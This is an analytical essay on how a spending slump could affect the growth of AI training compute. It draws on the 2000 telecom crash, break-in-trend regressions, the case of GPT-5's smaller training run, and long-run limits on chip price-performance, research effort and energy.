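The table measures the stock in dollars, as a multiple of annual spending before the change, so it doesn't show that later dollars buy better chips. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, the stock's computing power would grow 2.4x a year on the old trend. After a spending freeze, it would still grow about 2x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third, and then approach 1.4x. After a halving, its growth would fall to about 1.4x almost immediately.

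For a year or two, someone who watched only the installed compute might therefore miss that spending had stopped growing.

The delay would be shorter if chips wore out or became obsolete faster. If 40% of the stock were retired each year, in line with Storm's figure of two to three years for how long chips last, the stock would eventually grow by a factor of 2.3 with spending frozen, compared with 3.7 if 20% were retired each year.

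### How cheap chip time could get

After a crash, data centre owners would have more chips than customers wanted to rent. They would keep renting out chips as long as the rent covered electricity, repairs and staff, because shutting them down would not recover the money spent on construction. Even a bankruptcy would not necessarily take the chips out of use, since a new owner could buy the site cheaply and keep it running.

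The lowest rent an owner will accept therefore depends on running costs. Suppose these add 10–20% to the initial cost of a data centre over its lifetime. For every $100 of construction, the owner needs $110–120 of rent to recover the full cost, but only $10–20 to justify staying open. On these figures, rents could fall to 9–17% of the full-cost level. A minimum of 20–30% is more cautious because it allows for unsold hours and the cost of finding customers. If an owner needs $2 per hour of chip time to recover the full cost, the rent might then fall to 40–60 cents.

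At that floor, a fixed budget would rent three to five times as much compute, compared with 1.49 times as much if Nvidia's gross profit were removed. The gain equals about four years of progress at 1.4x a year, but it would not last, because nobody would build another data centre at such rents. As old chips wore out, supply would shrink and rents would rise until they covered the full cost of new equipment. The lower price of a new chip, however, would last as long as the chip designer's margin stayed low.

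Many developers could not take full advantage of lower rents either. A developer that owns its data centres has already paid for them, and one with a long fixed-price contract keeps paying that price. The gain would go mostly to companies with cash and few commitments, and even they would need enough of the cheap chips in one place, with fast connections between them, to train a frontier model. Rents would also stop falling well before they reached the floor if lower prices brought in enough new customers.

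### Lead times

Investors with plenty of money can still slow the growth of compute if they want to see results before they spend more. Using figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that investors are likely to scale up in steps. A developer builds a training system, releases a model and sees what it earns before investors pay for a system ten times larger. If investors committed to a thousandfold increase all at once, any mistake about the returns would be extremely expensive.

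Each step also takes longer than the last. Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a compute project to deploying the resulting model, based on what limits construction at each scale.

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
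| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Lead time grows by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment, over the whole range of investment. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute, and this was growing about 2.2x a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

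A delay that recurs with every tenfold increase causes a lasting slowdown. At 2.2x a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If each one takes an extra year, or 3.9 years in total, growth falls to 1.8x a year for as long as the delays recur. After a single one-year delay, growth would return to 2.2x a year.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps. At 2.2x a year, this takes 5.3 years and ends in late 2030. Simply adding 1.8 years of delay gives a date in the second half of 2032, not 2035.

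The later date does follow if delays build up over smaller steps. Suppose investors scale up 2.2x at a time and the first step takes a year. Each step covers about a third of a tenfold increase, so it takes four months longer than the one before. The whole increase then takes 9.3 years and ends in late 2034, close to Epoch AI's date, with growth slowing to about 1.3x a year by the end. The difference between 2032 and 2035 therefore depends on how often investors stop to check their returns, which is harder to estimate than the time needed to build a factory.

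Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect could be smaller, perhaps four months per tenfold step instead of eight, although its main estimate was a year. At four months, simple addition gives growth of 2.0x a year and a trillion-dollar cluster in 2031. Construction can also be much faster than the typical one to two years. xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and better measures of a model's value could let investors decide before its release.

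The strongest evidence against the waiting part of the argument comes from 2026. Cloud companies have signed trillions of dollars of commitments without waiting for the previous generation of data centres to pay off, and OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in a year. Companies can start a second project while still building the first, so a long lead time need not slow growth if investors are confident enough. The same Moody's analyst said the cloud companies see more risk in investing too little than too much.

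The construction part has held up better. Suppliers have sold almost all of their memory for AI systems for 2027 and 2028, Key4biz reports, and a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Storm expects the lead time of a very large data centre to grow from about two years to seven or more. Epoch AI's claim also covered only a developer's total compute. It thought training runs could still grow 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of that compute.

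### A model in which the world invests too little

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) implies, by contrast, that investment should be much higher. In the model, AI investment pays for compute and better software, which automate work and raise economic output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. A hypothetical planner chooses how much the world invests to maximise the present value of all future consumption. Epoch AI's essay on lead times reports that the optimal choice in this model is to invest $25 trillion at once, a result the essay calls dubious. The sum is about 25 times the industry's yearly capital spending and five times what Storm thinks companies will waste.

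The planner invests so much because compute in the model automates human work, which is worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. In the basic version of the model, the planner also knows in advance how much compute each task will take. *GATE* includes costs for expanding too quickly, but it leaves out most of the delays that arise when one project has to finish before the next can begin. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about what compute will achieve and lets it learn from results, which generally lowers investment.

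Storm and *GATE* disagree mainly about whether more compute will automate much of human work. Storm thinks it won't, so he considers even present spending too high. But a cloud company could accept *GATE*'s view of the technology and still invest far less than *GATE*'s planner. The planner counts every benefit to society, while the company can repay its lenders only from what customers pay it, and competition may pass most of the benefit on to those customers.

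## Telling a drop from slower growth in the record: the telecom crash and GPT-5

The US telecom industry boomed and crashed around 2000, and its record now covers more than two decades after the peak. Unlike the one-year forecasts for 2028, that is long enough to tell a one-time drop from a lasting slowdown, though the answer depends heavily on what one measures.

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the telecom boom to 1997, when new technology and new regulation transformed the industry. Market forecasts became very uncertain and turned out to be badly wrong. The bust began in 2000.

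### How far telecom investment fell

| Measure | Level in 2000 | Low point | Fall | Year it passed the 2000 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of wired carriers | $74.2 billion | $26.8 billion (2003) | 64% | Not by 2003 |
| Capital spending of broadband providers | $118.1 billion | $57.0 billion (2003) | 52% | Not by 2024 |
| Communication equipment bought by US businesses, in dollars | $123.3 billion | $82.2 billion (2003) | 33% | 2015 |
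| The same equipment as a quantity (2017 = 100) | 20.7 | 15.8 (2002) | 24% | 2004 |

The figures for wired carriers, the companies that run landline phone and data networks, come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Capital Expenditures* (2003) and its 2005 edition. These carriers' spending hardly changed in 2001 and then fell by more than half in 2002, according to the 2004 edition. Spending by wireless carriers fell less, by 18% between 2000 and 2003.

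The second row comes from the *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) by USTelecom, a trade association. Broadband providers spent $102.4 billion in 2022, their best year since the crash, and $89.6 billion in 2024, according to USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025). The 2024 figure is 24% below the pre-crash peak, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap.

The last two rows are official statistics for all US businesses from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. *Private fixed investment in equipment and software* measures spending, and *Real private fixed investment in equipment and software* measures the quantity of the same purchases. Spending took fifteen years to pass its old peak, but the quantity took only four because equipment kept getting cheaper.

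Dividing the dollar series by the quantity series gives an implied price, which fell 3.7% a year from 1995 to 2000 and 8.2% a year over the next five years. The faster fall seems to fit romeo's argument that a slump makes equipment cheaper, but there is another official price index, for the output of US communications equipment makers, and its decline barely sped up. According to FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, that index fell 3.3% a year before the crash and 3.5% a year afterwards. The faster fall in the implied price also lasted until at least 2017, and shrinking profit margins are unlikely to explain so many years of it.

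### Purchases and installed capacity

The installed stock of communication equipment kept growing even though annual purchases fell by a quarter. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year and the stock was growing 5% a year in 1990, the official quantities imply that it grew 16% in 2000, 5.5% in 2002 and 11% in 2007. These statistics don't measure traffic or the price of carrying data, so they don't show how much of the new capacity the carriers' customers used.

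The comparison with AI is weakest here, because chips age faster than telecom networks. A fibre cable can stay in use for decades, and its owner can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. If 40% of the telecom equipment had worn out every year, as Storm's estimate of chip lifetimes would suggest for AI, the stock would have shrunk by almost 4% in 2002 even with the same purchases. An AI slump would leave behind durable buildings and power connections, but the chips would lose much of their value within a few years.

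AI also has an advantage that telecom lacked, since a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. If AI capital spending followed the path of the wired carriers, annual compute purchases would rise by more than a third in the first year after the peak, fall to 14% below the peak in the second and return to about the peak level in the third, even with spending down 64%. They would still be far below trend, because at 2.38x a year they would have grown more than 13-fold in those three years.

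This calculation assumes that chips keep improving while the companies that make them are short of money. In the same surveys, capital spending by the US semiconductor industry fell by two thirds, from $26.1 billion in 2000 to $8.9 billion in 2003. But in Jones's figures, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at its usual pace through these years. That short slump in factory spending evidently did not stop chip progress, although a longer one, or a cut in research, might.

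### A regression with two terms

Economists separate a shift in level from a change in growth by fitting a trend that may break in both ways. For training compute, the equation is

ln Cₜ = a + b·t + d·Dₜ + s·(t − t₀)·Dₜ + eₜ

Here t is the year, t₀ is the year of the break, and Dₜ is 0 before the break and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the old growth rate in logarithms, d is the shift in level, s is the change in slope, and eₜ is the part the trend doesn't explain. In a pure one-time drop, s is zero and d is negative, so a threefold drop gives d = −1.10. In a pure slowdown, d is zero and s is negative, and slowing from 3.55x to 1.4x a year gives s = −0.93.

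The table shows the result of fitting this equation to the two official telecom series from 1990 to 2017. The fit leaves out 2001 as a transition year and places the break in 2002.

| Equipment purchases | Growth before | Shift in level | Growth after | Gap to the old trend in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In dollars | 10.9% a year | 1.7x lower | 3.2% a year | 5.0x |
| As a quantity | 13.7% a year | 1.4x lower | 12.5% a year | 1.7x |

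Spending therefore shows both a drop and a lasting slowdown. The quantity shows a clear drop but little change in growth. Its shift in level is more than four times its standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate), but its change in slope is only about as large as its standard error and could easily be zero. These standard errors are probably too small, because years above trend tend to follow one another. On the rough estimate above, installed capacity did not drop, and its growth slowed only for some years.

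Two choices affect the result for quantities. One is where to start the old trend. A trend fitted from 1995 covers mostly boom years, when purchases grew 18% a year, so the 12.5% growth after the crash counts as a slowdown. But it counts as a speedup if the trend starts in 1980, because purchases grew only about 9% a year from then to 2000. Forecasters of AI compute face the same choice, since nearly all of their data come from a boom.

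The other choice is the price index. With the index for equipment makers' output, the quantity bought in 2012 was only 3% higher than in 2000, so quantities would show a lasting slowdown too. With the official investment series, it was 2.3 times as high. Byrne and Corrado (2015) suspected that the official statistics were missing more and more of the fall in prices, which would understate growth in quantities. The gap between the yearly price trends in their own index and in the official one was 5 percentage points in 2005–2010 and 9 points in 2010–2014. Later revisions may have closed part of that gap. Researchers can measure training compute without a price index, by counting operations.

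### Why the break has to be in the equation

Fitting a single straight line through a sudden drop misrepresents the trend. Suppose compute grows 3.55x a year for six years, apart from one threefold drop in the middle. A line fitted to all six years gives growth of about 2.7x a year, even though compute grew 3.55x a year both before and after the drop. Extending that line would understate future growth.

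Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, found a similar error in the standard tests of whether shocks to an economy last. In a series with a "unit root", every shock permanently shifts the level, so the series has no fixed path to return to. The alternative is a series that fluctuates around a stable trend. Perron proved that if such a trend has a single break, the standard tests cannot rule out a unit root, however much data is available.

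He then built tests that allow for a break and applied them to American data. In a well-known set of 14 long economic series, he treated the crash of 1929 as a sudden change in level and rejected the unit root for 11 of them. In quarterly output after the Second World War, he treated the oil shock of 1973 as a change in slope and rejected the unit root again. On this reading, only two shocks had lasting effects on the American economy: the 1929 crash, which caused a drop, and the 1973 oil shock, which slowed growth.

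A single crash in AI compute would not be a reason to stop using trends to forecast it. Compute could follow one steady trend before the crash and another afterwards, and a forecaster who ignored the break might wrongly conclude that there was no trend.

Perron's method depends on knowing when the break happened. In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews objected to his assumption that the two events came from outside the data, because he knew about both before he ran his tests. A researcher who looks for the most dramatic year in a noisy series will usually find something that resembles a break. With AI compute, it would be safer to date the break from spending announcements than from the compute figures.

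### Growth that resumes from a lower level

Studies of financial crises give the best evidence that an economy can return to growth without regaining what it lost. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) found that, in a large set of rich and poor countries, the loss of output after a financial crisis was highly persistent, with no significant rebound, whereas output partly rebounded after civil wars. Their later summary, *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), put the persistent loss across 190 countries at 5% of output after a balance of payments crisis and 10% after a banking crisis. It also extended the finding to recessions of all types.

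The 2008 global financial crisis fits this pattern. Output in advanced and emerging economies still has not returned to its earlier trend (Hakamada, Lama and Medina, 2025), although standard textbook models treat crises as temporary.

These are averages, and individual countries differ a lot. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 returned to their old growth rates but never made up the lost output. Japan and Thailand kept growing more slowly and fell further below their old trends. Turkey eventually returned to its old trend after 2000, and Mexico rose above its own after 1994. Knowing that a crisis has happened is therefore not enough to tell which of the two patterns will follow.

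Banking crises are only a loose comparison for compute. A country keeps most of its workers and factories through a banking crisis, but AI developers could lose most of their outside funding in a year. Compute also grows much faster than a country's output. At 3.55x a year, it makes up a 10% loss in about a month.

Repeated one-time drops can also add up to a lasting slowdown. The working-paper version of Cerra and Saxena's *Growth dynamics* links crises and other negative shocks to lower long-run growth. This is consistent with one-time losses, because a country that has many crises permanently loses some output in each one. AI investment could behave the same way. If compute fell threefold every five years and grew 3.55x a year in between, its long-run average growth would be only about 2.85x a year.

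### How soon the two would look different

Suppose funding trouble could affect AI developers in one of two ways. Their training compute could immediately fall to a third of its level and then grow 3.55x a year as before, or it could keep growing without a drop, but more slowly, at 1.4x a year.

In the first outcome, compute always stays three times below the old trend. In the second, the gap after t years is (3.55 / 1.4)ᵗ. The two gaps are equal when

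t = ln 3 / ln (3.55 / 1.4) = 1.10 / 0.93 ≈ 1.2 years

For the first year, slower growth looks milder than a drop because it leaves more compute. The two levels then match, and a single measurement of compute at that point could not distinguish them. After three years, slower growth has left compute at about a fifth of what it would be after the drop.

Errors in the data delay the answer further. Suppose a new frontier model appears every three months, and outside estimates of its training compute scatter around the true trend by a factor of two. One year after the shock, the standard error of the new growth rate is about 0.9 in logarithms, nearly as large as the 0.93 difference between the two outcomes. After two years it falls to about 0.36, small enough for a fairly confident answer. Because developers also release models some time after training them, an observer who relied on model releases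 alone would probably need two and a half to three years.

### GPT-5, a drop with no fall in investment

Compute can also fall from one well-known model to the next for reasons unrelated to money. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. This was the first such fall in the GPT series, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier generations had each used around 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

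Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Post-training, which includes reasoning training, refines a model after pretraining. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods made extra post-training so effective that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needed $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

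OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and high-quality training data than it had. It was also under pressure from competitors. Anthropic's models had been better at coding, and Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness against Anthropic's smaller model as a "big disaster". So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

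Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. The final training run was smaller because OpenAI gave it a smaller share of a growing budget. If the GPT models were added to the regression above, GPT-5 would appear as a large one-time drop, but we couldn't tell from it whether margins had fallen or investors had pulled back.

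The shift had a limit. Post-training began as a tiny part of total compute, so developers could at first increase it tenfold every few months without adding much to the total. Once post-training makes up a large part of the total, tripling it means nearly tripling the whole budget. Epoch AI expected developers to reach that point within about a year of September 2025, and it predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that shortages of training data and suitable practice problems could prevent this.

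Other models besides GPT-5 also fell behind the trend. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while the compute of the largest models grew about 5x a year. Because the largest models were often not the best, a record of the largest training runs and a record of the most capable models can give very different growth rates for the same period. An analyst who switches from one record to the other partway through a series will create a false break in the trend.

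### What is known about the models of 2026

No developer seems to have published the training compute of a leading 2026 model, and there seem to be no outside estimates either. Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 therefore remains unconfirmed, although the model came out in September. Nesov's figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 is a projection from the size of training systems, so it cannot show whether developers are using those systems for single large runs.

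The record was incomplete even before 2026. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), training compute is known for only 44 of the 70 notable new models of 2023. The dataset contains only publicly known models, and it counts a model and its later post-trained versions as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry. That rule made little difference when post-training used little compute, but it could now hide a growing share of the total.

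The record also lags behind the hardware. Nesov's figure for 2024, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is roughly what a system built that year could deliver in one run. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, which came out in February 2025.

The same work offers a test that doesn't depend on any single model, which is to count the notable models that exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trends up to 2025 continued, there would be about 30 by the start of 2027. There would be about 10 in a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off after developers finish the systems already under construction. One developer's change of plan would affect this count less than it would affect a record of the largest run, but the count is of little use if developers keep their compute secret.

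That conservative scenario also shows how quickly a projected plateau can become outdated. In it, the cost of hardware for the largest training run reaches $30 billion by 2030, while the computing hardware at Abilene alone costs about $27 billion.

### Signs that would come earlier

Spending, chips and prices all change before the training compute of new models does, and together they can be used to tell a drop from slower growth when the two look alike in the compute record.

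| Observation | One-time drop | Lasting slowdown from weak funding | Compute moves to other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending plans | Cut, then rise at the old pace | Stay flat or grow slowly for several years | Keep rising |
| Computing power of chips shipped | Falls, then grows as before | Grows about as fast as price-performance | Keeps growing |
| Price of chip time | Falls sharply, then recovers | Falls, then follows the cost of new chips | Little change |
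| Margins | Fall, then recover or settle | Fall and stay low | Little change |
| Share of compute in final training runs | Little lasting change | Depends on what developers protect | Falls |

Spending plans are the earliest evidence, because cloud companies announce them up to a year ahead. The plan for the second year of a slump matters more than the plan for the first, since both kinds of slump begin with a bad year. Official statistics come later. Wired carriers' spending halved in 2002, but the Census Bureau didn't publish its figures until January 2004, and it later revised them down.

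Chip shipments show whether companies carry out their plans. Epoch AI's count of chip sales, measured in computing power, has grown about 2.5x a year. If spending halved for one year and then grew as before, shipments would fall to 0.7 times the previous year's level in the first year and grow 2.5x in the second. If spending stopped growing, shipments would grow 1.4x in both years. Two years of shipment data would therefore distinguish these cases sooner than the compute used to train new models could.

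The price of renting chips helps to explain a fall in growth. When shipments slow, falling rents mean that buyers have lost interest or money, while rising rents mean that suppliers cannot make enough chips and that a shortage of money is not the cause. The rise in rents in 2026 therefore pointed to scarce supply. The unsold servers reported in December would be an early sign of weak demand, but only if rents kept falling for several quarters, because a large batch of new chips can also push rents down for a while.

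Margins are harder to interpret on their own. Nvidia's margin can fall because its costs are rising, and a developer's can fall because of a price war or, as at Anthropic, because it has to rent expensive short-term compute to meet strong demand. Falling developer margins are useful evidence when revenue growth also slows and outside funding shrinks.

Outsiders could have explained GPT-5 at once if they had known what share of compute went into final training runs, but that is the figure they know least about. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users, according to press reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Anthropic's prospectus combines research and internal use, with no separate figure for final runs. If developers published the share each year, outsiders could tell whether a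 smaller final run came from a smaller compute budget or a smaller share of it.

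## After the mid-2030s: what chip progress and spending would have to do

By the mid-2030s, a slump that began around 2030 would have produced most of its one-time effects. Chip designers would have cut prices about as far as they could, AI chips would have taken over the spare capacity in advanced factories, and the largest developers would already control much of the world's computing power. After that, training compute could grow only through factors that keep growing every year.

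Even a small yearly gain adds up over long periods. An extra 10% a year multiplies compute by 1.6 after five years and by 6.7 after twenty.

### How long another 2,000-fold increase would take

The table shows how long Nesov's second 2,000-fold increase in compute would take at different growth rates.

| Yearly growth of compute | Years for a 2,000-fold increase | One combination that gives this growth |
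|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 80 | Spending 1.1x, no gain in price-performance |
| 1.2x | 42 | Flat spending, price-performance 1.2x |
| 1.4x | 23 | Flat spending, price-performance 1.4x |
| 1.55x | 17 | Spending 1.1x, price-performance 1.4x |
| 1.7x | 14 | Spending 1.2x, price-performance 1.4x |

Small differences in the growth rate matter much more when growth is slow. Going from 1.7x to 1.55x adds three years, while going from 1.2x to 1.1x adds 38.

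The answer depends most on how fast price-performance improves. Starting from growth of 1.55x a year, lowering price-performance growth from 1.4x to 1.2x a year adds ten years, while holding spending flat adds five. An equal percentage change in either growth factor would have the same effect, but price-performance growth is more uncertain, with plausible estimates from about 1.2x to 1.5x a year. Spending also matters more than the table shows if it pays for the research that improves chips.

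### Spending and chip production

Nesov and romeo jointly forecast growth of about 1.55x a year, in two versions. One combines spending growth of 1.1x with price-performance of 1.4x, and the other combines chip production of 1.3x with chip efficiency of 1.2x.

Nesov's $840 billion system in 2050 comes from spending growth of 1.1x a year. If the economy grows 2.5% a year, a developer's spending as a share of the economy would double every ten years. That can't continue forever, but one company's budget starts small enough that it could continue past 2050.

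The two versions agree only if silicon gets much cheaper. If production grows 1.3x a year for 17 years, it reaches 86 times its starting level, while spending that grows 1.1x a year reaches only five times its starting level. For one training system to keep the same share of production, the price per square millimetre has to fall about 15% a year. Nesov expected no such fall, and romeo's later forecast assumed only about 5% a year.

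If silicon gets 5% cheaper each year and spending grows 1.1x a year, the amount of silicon bought grows only about 1.16x a year. With chip efficiency improving 1.2x a year, compute grows 1.39x a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase takes 23 years instead of the 17 it would take with 1.3x production growth. The 1.3x figure therefore looks too high unless AI spending grows considerably faster than 1.1x a year.

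Over decades, the time it takes to build chip factories is less of an obstacle than finding customers who will pay for them. *GATE* cites a sample of 635 chip factory projects from 1990 to 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. Companies that start new factories every year can keep output growing despite this delay.

Slower expansion might even make compute cheaper. *GATE* assumes that the cost of each unit of compute rises steeply when the world expands its stock quickly. At the model's default settings, adding as much compute in a year as already exists costs ten times as much per unit as adding it very slowly. Adding half that amount costs 3.75 times the slow-expansion price per unit, so slowing from the first rate to the second cuts the unit cost by a factor of 2.7. Epoch AI chose these settings largely by judgement, so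 the actual saving could be much smaller. It would also happen only once, because unit costs stop falling once expansion settles at its new pace.

### What each new generation of chips adds

Smaller transistors have driven most of the growth in computing speed per unit of chip area. By romeo's estimate, this speed has grown about 1.35x a year. Fitting more transistors into the same area accounts for about 1.25x, and better chip design for the remaining 1.1x.

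Transistor density now seems to be growing much more slowly. TSMC (2025) said that its A14 manufacturing process, due in 2028, would fit over 20% more logic into the same area than its N2 process of 2025, which is only about 1.06x a year. TSMC (2026) announced that A13, due in 2029, will save another 6% of area, which is about the same pace.

romeo expected density to grow 1.1–1.2x a year until 2045, partly because of High-NA lithography machines, which can print finer patterns. But TSMC has no plans to use these machines for any process through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

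If density grows 1.06x a year and design still adds 1.1x, chip efficiency improves about 1.17x a year. In 2025, romeo would not bet on a rate as low as 1.16x. TSMC's plans cover only four of the years in romeo's forecast, so density growth could speed up again in the 2030s, but the forecast has been too high so far.

TSMC is also putting more silicon into each package. Its largest packages now hold 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. It plans packages of 14 times that area in 2028, with about ten large computing chips and 20 stacks of memory, and a wafer-sized system of 40 times the single-exposure area in 2029. Buyers pay for the extra silicon, so larger packages raise speed per package more than speed per dollar. Larger packages can still reduce spending on networking and other equipment around the chips, which makes up a large part of a data centre's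 cost.

Recent data on price-performance look better than the plans for density. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, a flat budget would buy 2,000 times as much compute after about 19 years. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its 2016 P100, which works out to about the same annual rate over a longer period.

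Three years is a short period for measuring this trend, because the gains come in spurts. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. In an older dataset, from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, the price-performance of the top graphics chips doubled every 2.95 years, or grew 26% a year. At that rate, the 2,000-fold increase would take 32 years.

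Combining the known sources of progress also gives a lower figure than the recent trend. Chip efficiency gains of 1.17x a year and a 5% annual fall in manufacturing costs combine to about 1.23x a year, and at that rate a flat budget would need 37 years. Nesov doubted that anyone could reconstruct the trend from its parts so far ahead, and he preferred to extend the trend. That is reasonable for the 2040s, when today's manufacturing plans will be long out of date. But for the early 2030s, TSMC's plans are a reason to expect less than 1.4x a year from the silicon itself, with packaging and cheaper equipment making up the difference.

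### If chip research stops growing

These growth rates all come from years when the industry kept increasing its research. This is why one reader of Nesov's post argued that flat chip sales would nearly stop hardware progress.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found an 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

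To measure research effort, the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers. It then divided the total by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired. The paper describes the results with an equation for how research produces ideas:

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

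A is the level of the technology, here the number of transistors on a chip. S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder as the technology advances. For growth to stay steady, S has to rise as fast as A^β. In the long run, therefore,

growth rate of A = growth rate of S / β

From 1971 to 2014, research effort grew about 6.8% a year and the number of transistors about 35%, which gives β ≈ 0.2. Each percentage point of growth in research effort therefore supports about five points of growth in transistors. Bloom and colleagues found much weaker diminishing returns in chips than in the US economy as a whole, where β is above 3. The number of chip researchers rose so much because the industry was advancing so fast.

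Price-performance growth of 1.4x a year is almost a doubling every two years, so the equation is easy to apply to Nesov's forecast. The table assumes a flat budget for training systems and β = 0.2, although β for price-performance could differ from β for transistor counts.

| Research effort after spending levels off | Years for price-performance to rise 2,000-fold |
|---|---|
| Grows 7% a year | 23 |
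| Grows 3% a year | 32 |
| Stays flat | 53 |
| Halves, then stays flat | 106 |

If research effort stayed flat, price-performance would improve about 100-fold in the first 23 years instead of 2,000-fold. This result depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues tried several measures of the industry's research effort, which imply values of β from about 0.14 to 0.22. Across that range, the 2,000-fold improvement would take between 40 and 58 years with flat research.

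The objection weakens a forecast of flat spending much more than one of slowly growing spending. Sustaining 1.4x annual growth in price-performance takes research growth of about 7% a year. Research spending has to grow slightly faster, about 8.6% a year if researchers' real wages rise 1.5% a year. Growth of 1.1x a year in AI companies' spending is just enough to fund this, provided that chip companies keep putting the same share of sales into research. The joint forecast is therefore consistent with 1.4x growth in price-performance, while Nesov's original forecast requires someone other than AI companies to pay for the growth in research.

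A cut in research might also do less harm than the table suggests. When many researchers work on the same problems, some of their work overlaps, so the last ones hired add less than the first. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

Bloom and colleagues tested one variant in which doubling the number of researchers yields only 1.7 times as many ideas. In that variant, halving research slows progress by 41% instead of 50%, and flat research delivers the 2,000-fold increase in a little over 40 years instead of 53.

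### Other sources of chip progress

Sales of computers, phones and other products also fund chip research. Most of the 18-fold rise in research effort came before the AI boom, when these sales paid for it. They still help cover the cost of new manufacturing processes, and TSMC is developing its A14 process for smartphones as well as AI. If these sales let research effort grow 3% a year while AI spending stayed flat, the 2,000-fold increase would take 32 years.

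Nvidia could also keep paying for its own research at today's level even if it lost a large part of its sales, because all its operating expenses, including research, come to about 8% of its revenue. But that is the flat case in the table, and steady progress requires research to grow.

Nesov replied that the benefits of this decade's construction may arrive late, because advances in chips take many years to develop. He suggested that manufacturers might also learn from experience, with costs falling as total past production rises. This could help in the early 2030s, but the effect would fade if production stopped growing. If production had grown 1.65x a year and then levelled off, total past production would take two years to double, four more to double again, and eight more to double a third time.

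He also pointed out that the price-performance trend has lasted for decades, even though people could rarely predict what would sustain it. Many have predicted its end. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* repeats a joke that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years, and names Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among those who have talked of it failing.

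This record is a good reason to distrust any particular date for the end of chip progress. It is weaker evidence about how a spending plateau would affect that progress, because the trend continued while research effort was growing, and nobody has observed it over two decades of flat research effort.

### Physical limits

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* used data on 1,948 graphics chips from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all progress in their performance. If transistors cannot shrink much below the size of a silicon atom, the paper's model implies that this progress will stop between about 2027 and 2035.

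TSMC's plans for 2028 and 2029 make the early end of that range unlikely, although the small gains in density are consistent with shrinking running out. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* argues that claimed limits often greatly understate how small and tightly packed devices could become. Even if shrinking stopped, price-performance could improve for a while, because factories would no longer become outdated every few years and their owners could spread construction costs over many more chips.

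Energy is another limit. The system that completes Nesov's second 2,000-fold increase would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations a second. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman) gives the H100's efficiency as up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. At that efficiency, the system would need 21 terawatts, more than the roughly 16 terawatts the world uses today. Building it would therefore require far more energy-efficient chips, however cheap chips get.

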